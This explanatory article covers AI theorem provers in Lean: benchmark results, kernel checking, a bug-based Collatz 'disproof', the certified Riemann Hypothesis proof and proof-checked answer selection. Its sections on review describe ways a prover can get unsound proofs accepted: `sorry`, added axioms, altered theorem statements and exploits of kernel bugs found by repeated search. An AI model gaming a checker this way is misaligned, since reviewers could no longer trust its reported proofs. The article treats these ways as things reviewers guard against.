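If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, the probability that all eight fail is 0.8⁸, or about 0.168, so pass@8 is about 83%. A system that writes formal proofs can use this gain because Lean identifies the attempt that worked. A chatbot that wrote eight prose answers would still have to decide which one was correct.

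The formula applies to a single theorem, and using it on a benchmark average can be misleading. Suppose a prover always solves two of ten problems and never solves the other eight. Its average success rate is 20% per attempt, but it still solves only two problems after eight attempts at each.

To estimate pass@k for one theorem, researchers usually sample n attempts, count the c successes and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Four successes in 32 attempts give a pass@8 of about 70%.

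Attempts also have to differ from one another. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) found that two versions of the specialised model Goedel-Prover-V2 did no better with 32 attempts than with one. They suspect the setting that varies the outputs had not taken effect.

The k in pass@k also doesn't measure the amount of work. Moalla and colleagues note that one attempt by the system Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one by another system, AxProverBase, allows 50 rounds of work. Both count as pass@1. Cost per problem is a better basis for comparison if it includes the failures.

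### From one problem to 672

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combined reinforcement learning with proof search, was an early success. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it worked on the non-geometry problems in Lean, while AlphaGeometry 2 worked on geometry. Jiang and colleagues report that the two systems together earned 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. Experts had translated the problems into formal language beforehand, so the result measured proof search, not autoformalization.

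DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, also from 2024, generated whole proofs. Its developers used feedback from Lean both for reinforcement learning and to guide a tree search.

PutnamBench tracks progress since then on one set of problems. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced the benchmark that July, the methods his team had tried had together solved 1 of its 640 Lean problems. The benchmark later grew to 672 problems, so some of the older systems in this table were tested on slightly fewer.

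| System | Budget per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 1,024 attempts | 47 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 184 attempts | 86 |
| Seed-Prover | "Medium" setting | 329 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip | 581 |
| Aleph Prover, January 2026 | $68 on average | 668 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 | About $1.08 on average | 598 |
| GPT-5.5 in h1, with retries | About $18 on average | 672 |
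| Aleph Prover, August 2026 | About $74 on average | 672 |

The first five rows come from the January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). The h1 figures are from Moalla and colleagues, who estimated some of the costs. The last row is a company's own claim, from Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*.

Goedel-Prover-V2, ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle all date from 2025. Goedel-Prover-V2's developers trained it to correct its own proofs. Seed-Prover and Aristotle each add a larger search procedure to a prover trained by their own developers. Harmonic describes Aristotle as working at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad, but its scores can be hard to compare with those of general models. Epoch AI charts results on ProofBench, a test of undergraduate and graduate theorems in which models have the same tools and up to 40 turns per problem.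 Aristotle is on the underlying leaderboard, but it runs in its own software and Epoch AI leaves it off the chart.

*Numina Fuse* (2026) states that five systems had reported solving all 672 PutnamBench problems by 30 September 2026. Researchers can no longer use the benchmark to rank the best provers by score, though they can still compare costs. Many of its problems also have published solutions that the models may have seen in training. The 2026 Olympiad is better evidence because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out before it. In h1, the model proved all six problems at about $8 each.

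Models still fail some problems on harder tests. In h1, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 90 of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. It also proved 78 of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled, and 14 of 23 qualifying-exam theorems from several fields. It settled eight of 236 targets listed as open.

Lean's public leaderboard ranks provers on hard problems, most of which have known informal proofs. In late 2026, Axiom Math's prover was first with 264 problems solved, including Wang and Zahl's recent theorem on the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions.

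Search time also matters for a chatbot. Logical Intelligence reports an average of just over six hours per proof, and Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* records 110 minutes and 7 million tokens for a single problem. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), however, agents proved every theorem in a benchmark about computer programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. Few users would wait even three minutes for each claim in a reply, so a chatbot would have to choose which claims to check or stop many searches early.

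### General models and specialised provers

Until recently, general models were poor at finding formal proofs. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 28 PutnamBench problems, or 4.2%, with one attempt and at most ten tool calls per problem. GPT-5.5 did much better in h1, partly because it is a newer model and partly because it searched for much longer with better tools.

Moalla and colleagues separated the effect of the model from that of the surrounding software by running the same model in different systems. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems and h1 solved 69. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, while h1 lets the model make small edits and search Mathlib at any point. The team designed h1 and ran both systems itself, but a gap this large suggests that a low score may reflect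 the software as much as the model.

Klingner and colleagues compared 14 models in a simpler set-up, on 50 problems from each of two benchmarks. miniF2F consists of self-contained competition problems. In miniCTX, new definitions and lemmas come before the theorem, as in a working mathematician's file. Models had either 32 separate attempts at each problem or up to 32 in sequence, where on each retry the model saw its previous proof and Lean's error messages.

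With sequential repair, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% of the miniF2F problems and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 86% of the miniCTX problems. Specialised provers did reasonably well on miniF2F, but on miniCTX, with separate attempts, they trailed the weakest general model by more than 20 percentage points. The authors suggest that specialised training had fitted them too closely to problems without context. The generic prompt given to every model also put them at a disadvantage. The two versions of Goedel-Prover-V2 had previously scored 84.6% and 88.1% on miniF2F with their own prompt format.

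Compared with separate attempts, repair raised scores by an average of 7.7 percentage points on miniF2F but lowered them by 1.4 on miniCTX. On miniCTX, Opus 4.7 rose from 64% to 86%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell by 24 points. The researchers suspect that long error messages crowd out useful information in some models. Small differences mean little because each of the 50 problems is worth two points and the repair sequence was run only once.

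Their set-up also prevented models from changing the theorem. Given the earlier claim that a < b implies ac < bc, a model could add the missing assumption that c is positive and return a correct proof of the amended theorem. Klingner and colleagues' software extracts only the proof and attaches it to the original statement. Lean then rejects the proof because it relies on an assumption that the original doesn't include. The software also rejects any proof that contains `sorry` or a similar placeholder. A chatbot needs the same safeguards, although these safeguards cannot help if the original formal statement was a bad translation.

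Yang and colleagues also found that general models did better than specialised provers on 200 problems in applied mathematics. Given 16 attempts, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro each solved 6%, GPT-5.1 solved 4.5%, and the specialised Goedel and Kimina provers each solved 4%. Many of the problems require a definition or an algorithm before the proof, and the team observed that specialised models often skipped that part and went straight to proof tactics. But the lead was at most four problems, and no model solved any of the 100 hard ones. The searches were also short and used models from 2025, so they are weak evidence of what a long repair loop could achieve in late 2026.

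### Theorems that do not exist

Provers invent theorems much as chatbots invent articles. One exercise in Yang and colleagues' benchmark concerns the convex hull of a set, which is the smallest convex set that contains it. For three points that do not lie on a line, it is the filled-in triangle between them. The exercise asks for a proof that the convex hull is the intersection of all convex sets that contain the original set. A model answered with one line:

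```
exact (convexHull_eq_sInter C).symm
```

The command `exact` gives Lean a complete proof, and `.symm` swaps the two sides of an equation. The name `convexHull_eq_sInter` follows Mathlib's naming style and describes the right fact, but Mathlib has no theorem with that name, so Lean rejects the proof with an unknown-name error. Mathlib proves the fact under the name `convexHull_eq_iInter`. The two names are so similar that a reader skimming the proof could easily have accepted the wrong one.

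Yang and colleagues classified 3,189 of DeepSeek-R1's error messages and attributed 47.3% to theorems or definitions that do not exist. Klingner and colleagues put only 7.7% of failures across their 14 models in a similar category. The two studies used different models, problems and categories, so the figures don't establish a trend.

Search tools help provers avoid such errors, because a prover that can look up `convexHull` does not have to guess what Mathlib calls the theorem. When Moalla and colleagues removed h1's library search and its tools for looking up definitions and testing code fragments, h1 solved 49 problems in the PutnamBench sample, down from 69. Restoring any one search tool, or the tool for testing code, recovered most of the loss.

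### Proof, counter-proof or neither

A search can end with a proof, a counter-proof or neither. A counter-proof of the claim that a < b implies ac < bc could be:

```
theorem scaled.disproof :
    ¬ ∀ (a b c : ℝ), a < b → a * c < b * c := by
  intro h
  have bad := h 0 1 0 (by norm_num)
  norm_num at bad
```

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∀ means "for all". The proof assumes that the claim holds for all numbers, then applies it to a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. This gives 0 < 0, which is false, so the claim cannot hold for all numbers.

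The negation has to cover the whole statement. If the prover negated only the conclusion, it would have to show that ac ≥ bc whenever a < b, which is also false (take c = 1). Under the instructions in h1, the model must therefore put every variable and assumption inside the negation. It may switch to a disproof only once it has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous argument for the negation, not merely because the proof seems hard.

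Mathematicians proved the Poincaré conjecture two decades ago, but the h1 system disproved one formal version of it because that version omitted a condition.

If the search finds neither a proof nor a disproof, the cause is often the limits of the prover or its budget. All sixteen of h1's attempts at the open problem Erdős 125 ended in Lean timeouts, but AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate system using the same language model, solved it. The history of PutnamBench shows the same thing on a larger scale.

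More computing time will not settle every statement. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that if a system of axioms is consistent, can express basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then there are some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A prover has no general way to recognise these statements, so a search that can never succeed may look the same as one that needs more time. Chatbot users are unlikely to ask about many such statements, and a short time limit will be a far more common reason for failure.

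Whether a failed search should lower confidence in a claim depends on the prover's record with similar claims. Suppose 900 of a chatbot's 1,000 claims are true, and the prover proves 80% of the true ones and disproves half of the false ones. That leaves 180 true claims and 50 false ones unsettled, so 22% of the unsettled claims are false, compared with 10% of the original 1,000. On harder material, the prover might settle only 10% of each kind, leaving 810 true claims and 90 false ones, and the share of false claims would still be 10%.

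## Checking the proof, and what acceptance certifies

When a search produces a proof, the kernel must accept or reject it. In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and in November it accepted a correct proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that no mathematician yet fully understood.

### How the kernel checks a proof

In Lean, a large program called the elaborator runs a proof's tactics and writes the result as a single expression in a minimal language. The kernel then checks that expression. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business.

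In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, just as ℕ and ℝ are types, and a proof is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. The last step of the table proof, from m ≤ x and x ≤ M to m ≤ M, looks like this:

```
theorem corner (m x M : ℝ) (h₁ : m ≤ x) (h₂ : x ≤ M) : m ≤ M :=
  le_trans h₁ h₂
```

Mathlib's `le_trans` states that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c. The kernel substitutes m, x and M for a, b and c, and confirms that `h₁` has the type m ≤ x and `h₂` the type x ≤ M. The whole expression therefore has the type m ≤ M, which matches the theorem. If `h₂` had the type y ≤ M for some other number y, the kernel would reject the proof.

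The kernel can be small because it does not search. In the earlier proof that x² + 1 is positive, the prover had to find `sq_nonneg`, but the kernel only has to compare types. Developers can make tactics such as `linarith` as complicated as they like, because a correct kernel rejects any faulty expression that a buggy tactic produces. It also rejects faulty proofs written by a language model.

Lean's rules come from type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced in 1903 after he found a contradiction in the idea of a set of all sets that do not contain themselves. Type theory treats such a construction as a syntax error. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper that translates a close relative of Lean's logic into standard set theory with some added assumptions about very large sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore also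 be a contradiction in the extended set theory.

That is reassuring about the rules, but the kernel is a program that people wrote. It has to process complicated definitions and decide when two different expressions are equivalent, and several bugs in that code were discovered in 2026.

### What a reviewer checks besides acceptance

If the kernel works correctly, acceptance establishes that the theorem follows from the axioms it uses. A reviewer must still check the axioms, the theorem and the definitions. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends a series of tests for AI-generated proofs, starting with whether the formal statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles.

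A very large proof can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He would not make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A file can compile with parts missing. Lean issues a warning when a lemma contains `sorry`, but it lets later theorems use that lemma as if someone had proved it. An extra axiom is another way to skip the work:

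```
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem riemann : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
#print axioms riemann
```

The kernel accepts this theorem because it follows from the axiom. The last line makes Lean list every axiom behind the theorem, including `shortcut`. If the proof relies on an unfinished lemma, the list also includes `sorryAx`.

According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, Mathlib rests on three standard axioms:

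| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Treating two statements as equal if each implies the other |
| `Classical.choice` | Picking an element from any type that has at least one |
| `Quot.sound` | Treating objects as equal when a definition groups them together, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4 |

Any other name in the list needs an explanation. For example, the tactic `native_decide` leaves part of a calculation to Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. Ordinary code outside the kernel can fail badly. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a flaw in a function that cuts up text to make Lean display an implausibly short proof as checked.

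The reviewer also has to find the main theorem in the file. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had only supplied the code alongside the papers, without claiming that it always stated the main theorem.

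A correctly stated theorem can still depend on wrong definitions. Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. Many of these lines define the sporadic groups, exceptional cases that fit no general pattern, and most of them are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, because a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false, but the proof is weaker evidence than a review of the definitions by experts would be.

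Finally, a reviewer can run the proof through checkers written by other people. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that two versions are unlikely to share a bug. Lean files can include metaprograms, which run during compilation, and a malicious one could interfere with a kernel running in the same process. A cautious reviewer therefore first exports the proof to a file that contains no runnable code. For proofs that may be dishonest, Lean (2026) recommends the tool comparator, which checks the submitted theorem against a trusted statement.

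### The Collatz disproof

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1. Mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved the conjecture.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

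Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. This exposed the problem, since every statement follows from `False` and the same trick would have proved the Collatz conjecture just as easily.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian, quotes at length from Leonardo de Moura's postmortem. The bug concerned inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or one more than another natural number. Definitions can also be nested, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. To process a nested definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. In doing so, it lost track of any parameter that the type's members did not use, and never checked the expression the user had supplied for it. An invalid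 expression there could lead to a proof of `False`.

Ordinary Lean code would not have triggered this fault, because the elaborator checks the same position and rejects the invalid expression. The disproof bypassed that check by using a metaprogram to send its definition straight to the kernel. De Moura attributes the fault to a bug in the implementation, not to Lean's theory.

The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a repaired version of Lean came out the same day, 28 July. Because a formal proof is a file, anyone can recheck older proofs with the repaired kernel.

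Nanoda had a different bug. It checked the position that Lean's kernel skipped, but it failed to verify a type name in expressions that extract one component from a larger object. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and Bailey had fixed it, a week before Gopinathan's report about Lean, so the current version of nanoda did not have the flaw that the disproof needed.

De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. However, the chance that both programs accept a false proof can't be estimated by multiplying two small probabilities, because the disproof put exactly the kind of expression that the old nanoda would accept in the spot that Lean's kernel did not inspect. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner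 suggests that the two bugs surfaced so close together because models had become good enough to find them.

Checkers also need independently written code. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its treatment of inductive types was ported from the kernel. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the comparator tool did not protect against this bug either. The opposite happened with a later kernel bug. According to the Lean release notes, nanoda accepted a bogus proof based on that bug, but the developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it. A reviewer who used only one of these two checkers, in the versions available at the time, would have missed one of the false proofs.

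Lean is not unusual in having such bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that researchers have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. The danger is small for most theorems because an honest author is unlikely to stumble on an exploit. A prover that tries thousands of times to get a proof accepted is more likely to find one.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for a number s greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would mean that the prime numbers are distributed about as evenly as possible.

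Mathlib contained a formal statement of the hypothesis well before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project behind it. In essence, the definition is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The symbol ℂ stands for the complex numbers and `s.re` for the real part of s. The condition with `n` excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics, although Lean assigns it one. The project also used its definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a classical result from the same area. This is some evidence that the definitions are right, because serious mistakes in them would probably have hindered the proof.

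On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the proof has 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. By Alpöge's account, he began serious work on 6 October and made the decisive advance on 15 November. A day later he and Claude had extended the argument to a version of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions.

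Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* outlines the approach. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced this technique with a series of transformations and credits Claude with determining how many were needed.

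Certification came one day after the release, in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed this joint statement, which expresses "full confidence" in the proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran his own tests and published a log of them. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports his results on the axioms. Together, the checks covered these risks:

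| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The library does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors, and the same exported proof each time |
| The theorem is not the Riemann Hypothesis | Two tools, comparator and con-leche, compared it with a file that imports only Mathlib | Exact match |
| The proof assumes something extra | Sutherland listed the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard axioms |
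| Lean's kernel has a bug | Several independent checkers, in different programming languages, read the proof | All accepted it |
| Lean's logic has a flaw | Two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, read the proof | Both accepted it |
| The files contain malicious code | The checkers worked on an export with no runnable code | Such code could not affect them |

The con-leche and con-ron checkers are a stronger safeguard than an ordinary second checker because each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound. This guarantee addresses both the kind of programming error behind the Collatz case and doubts about Lean's logic, but the checker still has to run on a computer that works correctly.

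Finding the proof took weeks, but HeadTopics reports that nanoda checked all of it in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. With lean4lean, five files initially hit a limit on the number of steps but passed when Sutherland raised it. Xataka reports that he put the chance of something being wrong at approximately zero.

*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that two of Sutherland's tests were still running on 22 November: a repeat check of the complete export by Lean's official kernel and an end-to-end run of the procedure. The official kernel had already accepted the proof in the communities' own checks, so these tests were extra confirmation. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the verification and found no errors.

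The joint statement certifies the classical Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland's tests also covered the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar to the zeta function and are used to study primes in arithmetic progressions. Neither result settles the hypothesis for wider families of L-functions.

### A certified theorem without an explanation

Alpöge published a four-page note with the Lean files but no human-readable proof. He said a full written version would be unreadable and mentioned a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. The page count is doubtful, since IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about it.

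Alpöge warns in one of the note's footnotes that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude worked out. His description of them draws on a machine-written summary and, he concedes, "might make zero sense". He says the Lean code should settle any doubt.

The code can settle doubts about the theorem, but the kernel does not check the note that describes the proof. A mistake in the note therefore cannot make the theorem false, and 17 million lines of valid Lean are no evidence that the note describes the argument correctly. The note could give the wrong reason for a step, or describe a step that the proof does not contain. A chatbot can make the same mistakes when it explains a claim that has been proved in Lean. To test such a description, someone has to compare it with the formal proof or work out the argument again.

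Mathematicians had a verified theorem for the Riemann Hypothesis before they had a readable argument, but for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, the readable argument came first. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. As Xataka recounts, twelve referees studied it for four years and declared themselves 99% certain that it was correct. They could not fully verify it. Hales then started a project to formalize the proof, which finished in 2014 after about 20 work-years.

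How much this matters depends on what a mathematician wants from a proof. Hales wrote in October that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. By that standard, a certified theorem is useful immediately. Many results in number theory, and some in computing, depend on the generalised Riemann Hypothesis. Those that need only the version for Dirichlet L-functions no longer depend on an unproved assumption, even if nobody can yet explain why that version is true.

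Other mathematicians regret the lack of an explanation. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields Medalist, said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and pointed out that no human yet fully understood it. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the new ideas. Unwire.hk reports that Rubinstein has already released a draft guide to the methods in the proof.

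The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, applies a different test: a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but said that understanding it would take time. He also said the prize's rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era," and by December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize for work that relied so heavily on Claude.

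## Checking a chatbot's reasoning while it answers

A chatbot usually writes out intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Some researchers run a proof checker on finished solutions and use the results to choose among them. Others let the model call the checker while it is still reasoning.

### Voting among solutions that pass

A model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Majority voting samples many solutions and keeps the most common final answer. It fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

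Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Trust*, limited the vote to solutions that passed a proof check. One of their test questions describes a herd of two-humped camels and one-humped dromedaries, with 180 heads and 304 humps in total, and asks for the number of dromedaries. A model might wrongly divide 304 by 2 to get 152 camels and report 28 dromedaries. The correct answer is 56 dromedaries, with 124 camels.

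For each question, the system sampled 64 solutions. It extracted the final answer from each one and translated the question and the answer together into a theorem. The researchers used the proof assistant Isabelle, but in Lean the theorem for the correct answer could read:

```
theorem herd (c d : ℕ) (heads : c + d = 180)
    (humps : 2 * c + d = 304) : d = 56
```

A solution that ends with 28 dromedaries leads to the same theorem with `d = 28`, which is false. The language model then turned the written solution into an outline of a formal proof, and Isabelle's automatic tools tried to fill the gaps. The system made ten attempts per solution and counted it as verified if any succeeded. If none of the 64 solutions passed, the system used an ordinary majority vote.

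Making ten attempts also raises the chance that a bad translation will make a wrong answer provable. If that chance were 2% per attempt, it would be 18% over ten attempts. Zhou and colleagues therefore added two filters. One discarded vacuous translations, whose assumptions contradict each other. For the other, they asked the language model whether the translation was faithful.

A single solution from Google's Minerva 62B was correct on 48.6% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Majority voting raised this to 67.2%, and voting only among verified solutions raised it to 71.4%. Having GPT-3.5 rather than Minerva translate the theorem statements raised the score to 79.4% for the same solutions. This gain of 8 percentage points was larger than the 4.2 points that verification had added with Minerva as translator. With GPT-3.5 as translator, the system beat majority voting by 12 points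 in number theory but by only 2 in algebra. The researchers left out geometry and probability, which Isabelle did not support well.

The system mostly checked answers rather than reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues skipped the proof outline and gave the theorem directly to Isabelle's automatic tools, the number theory score fell only from 31.9% to 29.2%. A solution could therefore count as verified even if it reached 56 dromedaries through two errors that cancelled out.

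### Scoring a solution step by step

Safe, the system in which Liu and colleagues translate a solution one step at a time, checks the working itself. After a prover has tried the translated steps, each step is in one of four states:

| State | What happened | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| No check needed | The translator marked the step as trivial | The step only repeats or summarises something |
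| Translation failed | The system got no valid Lean statement | The step is hard to express in Lean, or the translator made mistakes |
| Proved | Lean accepted a proof | The step follows from its assumptions, if the translation is faithful |
| Not proved | Up to 16 proof attempts failed | The step is false, the translation is wrong, or the proof is too hard |

Safe does not search for counter-proofs, and rejecting every solution with an unproved step would discard many correct ones. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to calculate a score between 0 and 1 from the sequence of states, such as "proved, proved, not proved, proved", without using the solution's text. About 2,000 solutions to 500 problems, labelled by whether the final answer was right, were enough to train it.

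Safe then combines this score with one from a reward model, which scores another model's answers, or individual steps in them, without proving them correct. It uses a weighted product of the two scores, so a very low score from either counts heavily against the solution. Safe samples five solutions and keeps the one with the highest combined score, a method known as best-of-five.

The main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems for high-school students. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

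| Method | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 49.1 | 76.9 |
| Majority vote of five | 50.5 | 78.9 |
| Best-of-five, formal evidence alone | 55.1 | 78.9 |
| Best-of-five, best single reward model | 58.1 | 79.8 |
| Best-of-five, best pair of reward models | 59.6 | 79.8 |
| Best-of-five, Safe (formal evidence and a reward model) | 60.0 | 80.4 |
| Always choosing a right answer if one of the five is right | 70.8 | 87.8 |

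Formal evidence alone raised Llama 3.1's score by six percentage points over a single answer, but it did not beat the best reward model, which had no access to proofs. Adding formal evidence to a reward model raised the score from 58.1% to 60.0%. Much of that increase may come from combining any two different scores, since a pair of ordinary reward models reached 59.6%, about two problems in 500 behind Safe. Safe's lead over the best such pair was similarly small for GPT-4o and the older Llama 3.0, but it was 2.3 points for DeepSeek-Math.

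The last row shows the limit for any method that chooses among five solutions. On 29.2% of the problems, none of Llama 3.1's five answers was right, so even a perfect checker could not have selected a correct one.

### Why proved steps can lead to a wrong answer

The careless solution to the herd question shows why formal evidence about single steps can be weak. Its two calculations, 304 ÷ 2 = 152 and 180 − 152 = 28, are correct, and Lean can prove both. But the solution wrongly assumes that every hump belongs to a camel. If the translator writes down only the arithmetic, Safe will record both steps as proved even though the answer is wrong.

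The step "304 humps make 152 camels" combines a division with the assumption that each camel has two humps. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for evaluating written proofs, has a language model split such steps into smaller ones, then list the available assumptions and the current goal after each change, as Lean does in a proof state. This makes a hidden assumption easier to find, but the method still relies on the language model to write it down.

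Liu and colleagues measured how well the result of checking a step predicted whether the final answer was right. Steps that Lean accepted came from solutions with a right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps that the prover failed on. The difference is useful but modest. A single error can make the final answer wrong even when many steps are correct, and an unproved step may still be sound.

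For the same reason, Safe's proof rate of 81.2% does not mean that 81.2% of the reasoning was right. It is the share of statements proved in FormalStep, a collection of 30,809 Lean statements that the team made from Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 problems. Those solutions contained 43,652 steps, so Lean accepted a proof for about 57% of all steps. Some of the rest needed no check. GPT-4o-mini rated 18.6% of the Lean statements a poor match for the original steps.

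Checking steps this way also takes many language model queries. The system averaged about one translation attempt and seven proof attempts per step, and each attempt requires a query. With a limit of eight proof attempts instead of 16, the average number of proof attempts fell to 2.67, and the prover still proved over 80% of the statements. Liu and colleagues estimate that Safe needs four to eight times as many model queries as a reward model that scores single steps.

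A developer could instead spend that money on sampling more solutions. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the researchers found that checking five solutions thoroughly was better than sampling more and scoring them with a cheaper reward model. For the weaker Llama 3.0, whose solutions were often poor, sampling more could be as good.

### Calling the checker during the reasoning

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a checker that it can call in the middle of its reasoning, as it might call a calculator. Suppose the model has just concluded that the herd contains 152 camels. It sends the checker an English sentence stating the claim and its assumptions, including the totals of 180 heads and 304 humps.

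A specialised translator from the Goedel family writes the claim in Lean. If the statement compiles, a language model translates it back into English and judges whether it still matches the original sentence. HERMES allows up to four attempts at this stage. A prover from the same family then tries to prove both the statement and its negation, again with up to four attempts. In this example, it could prove the negation, because 124 camels and 56 dromedaries satisfy both assumptions and 124 is not 152.

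The model receives one of three verdicts. "Correct" means that Lean accepted a proof, so the model can build on the step. "Incorrect" means that Lean accepted a counter-proof, and the model should revise the step. "Verification failure" means that the system either found no acceptable translation or found neither a proof nor a counter-proof. The model may continue, but it should check the step itself.

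HERMES also stores every step it has proved. When the model submits a new step, the system retrieves the three most similar stored steps and adds them to the translation as assumptions. For example, once the system has proved that there are 124 camels, a later step can use that number without a new proof. But if a mistranslation leads the checker to accept a false step, later proofs will use that step as a premise.

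Some translations also require choosing how to represent the world. In one example from the paper, the model has to count the outfits possible with five shirts, six pairs of pants and eight hats. The translator represents the clothes as sets of five, six and eight numbers and states that there are 240 ways to choose one number from each. Lean can check this count, but not the question's unstated assumption that any shirt can go with any hat.

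### How much HERMES helped

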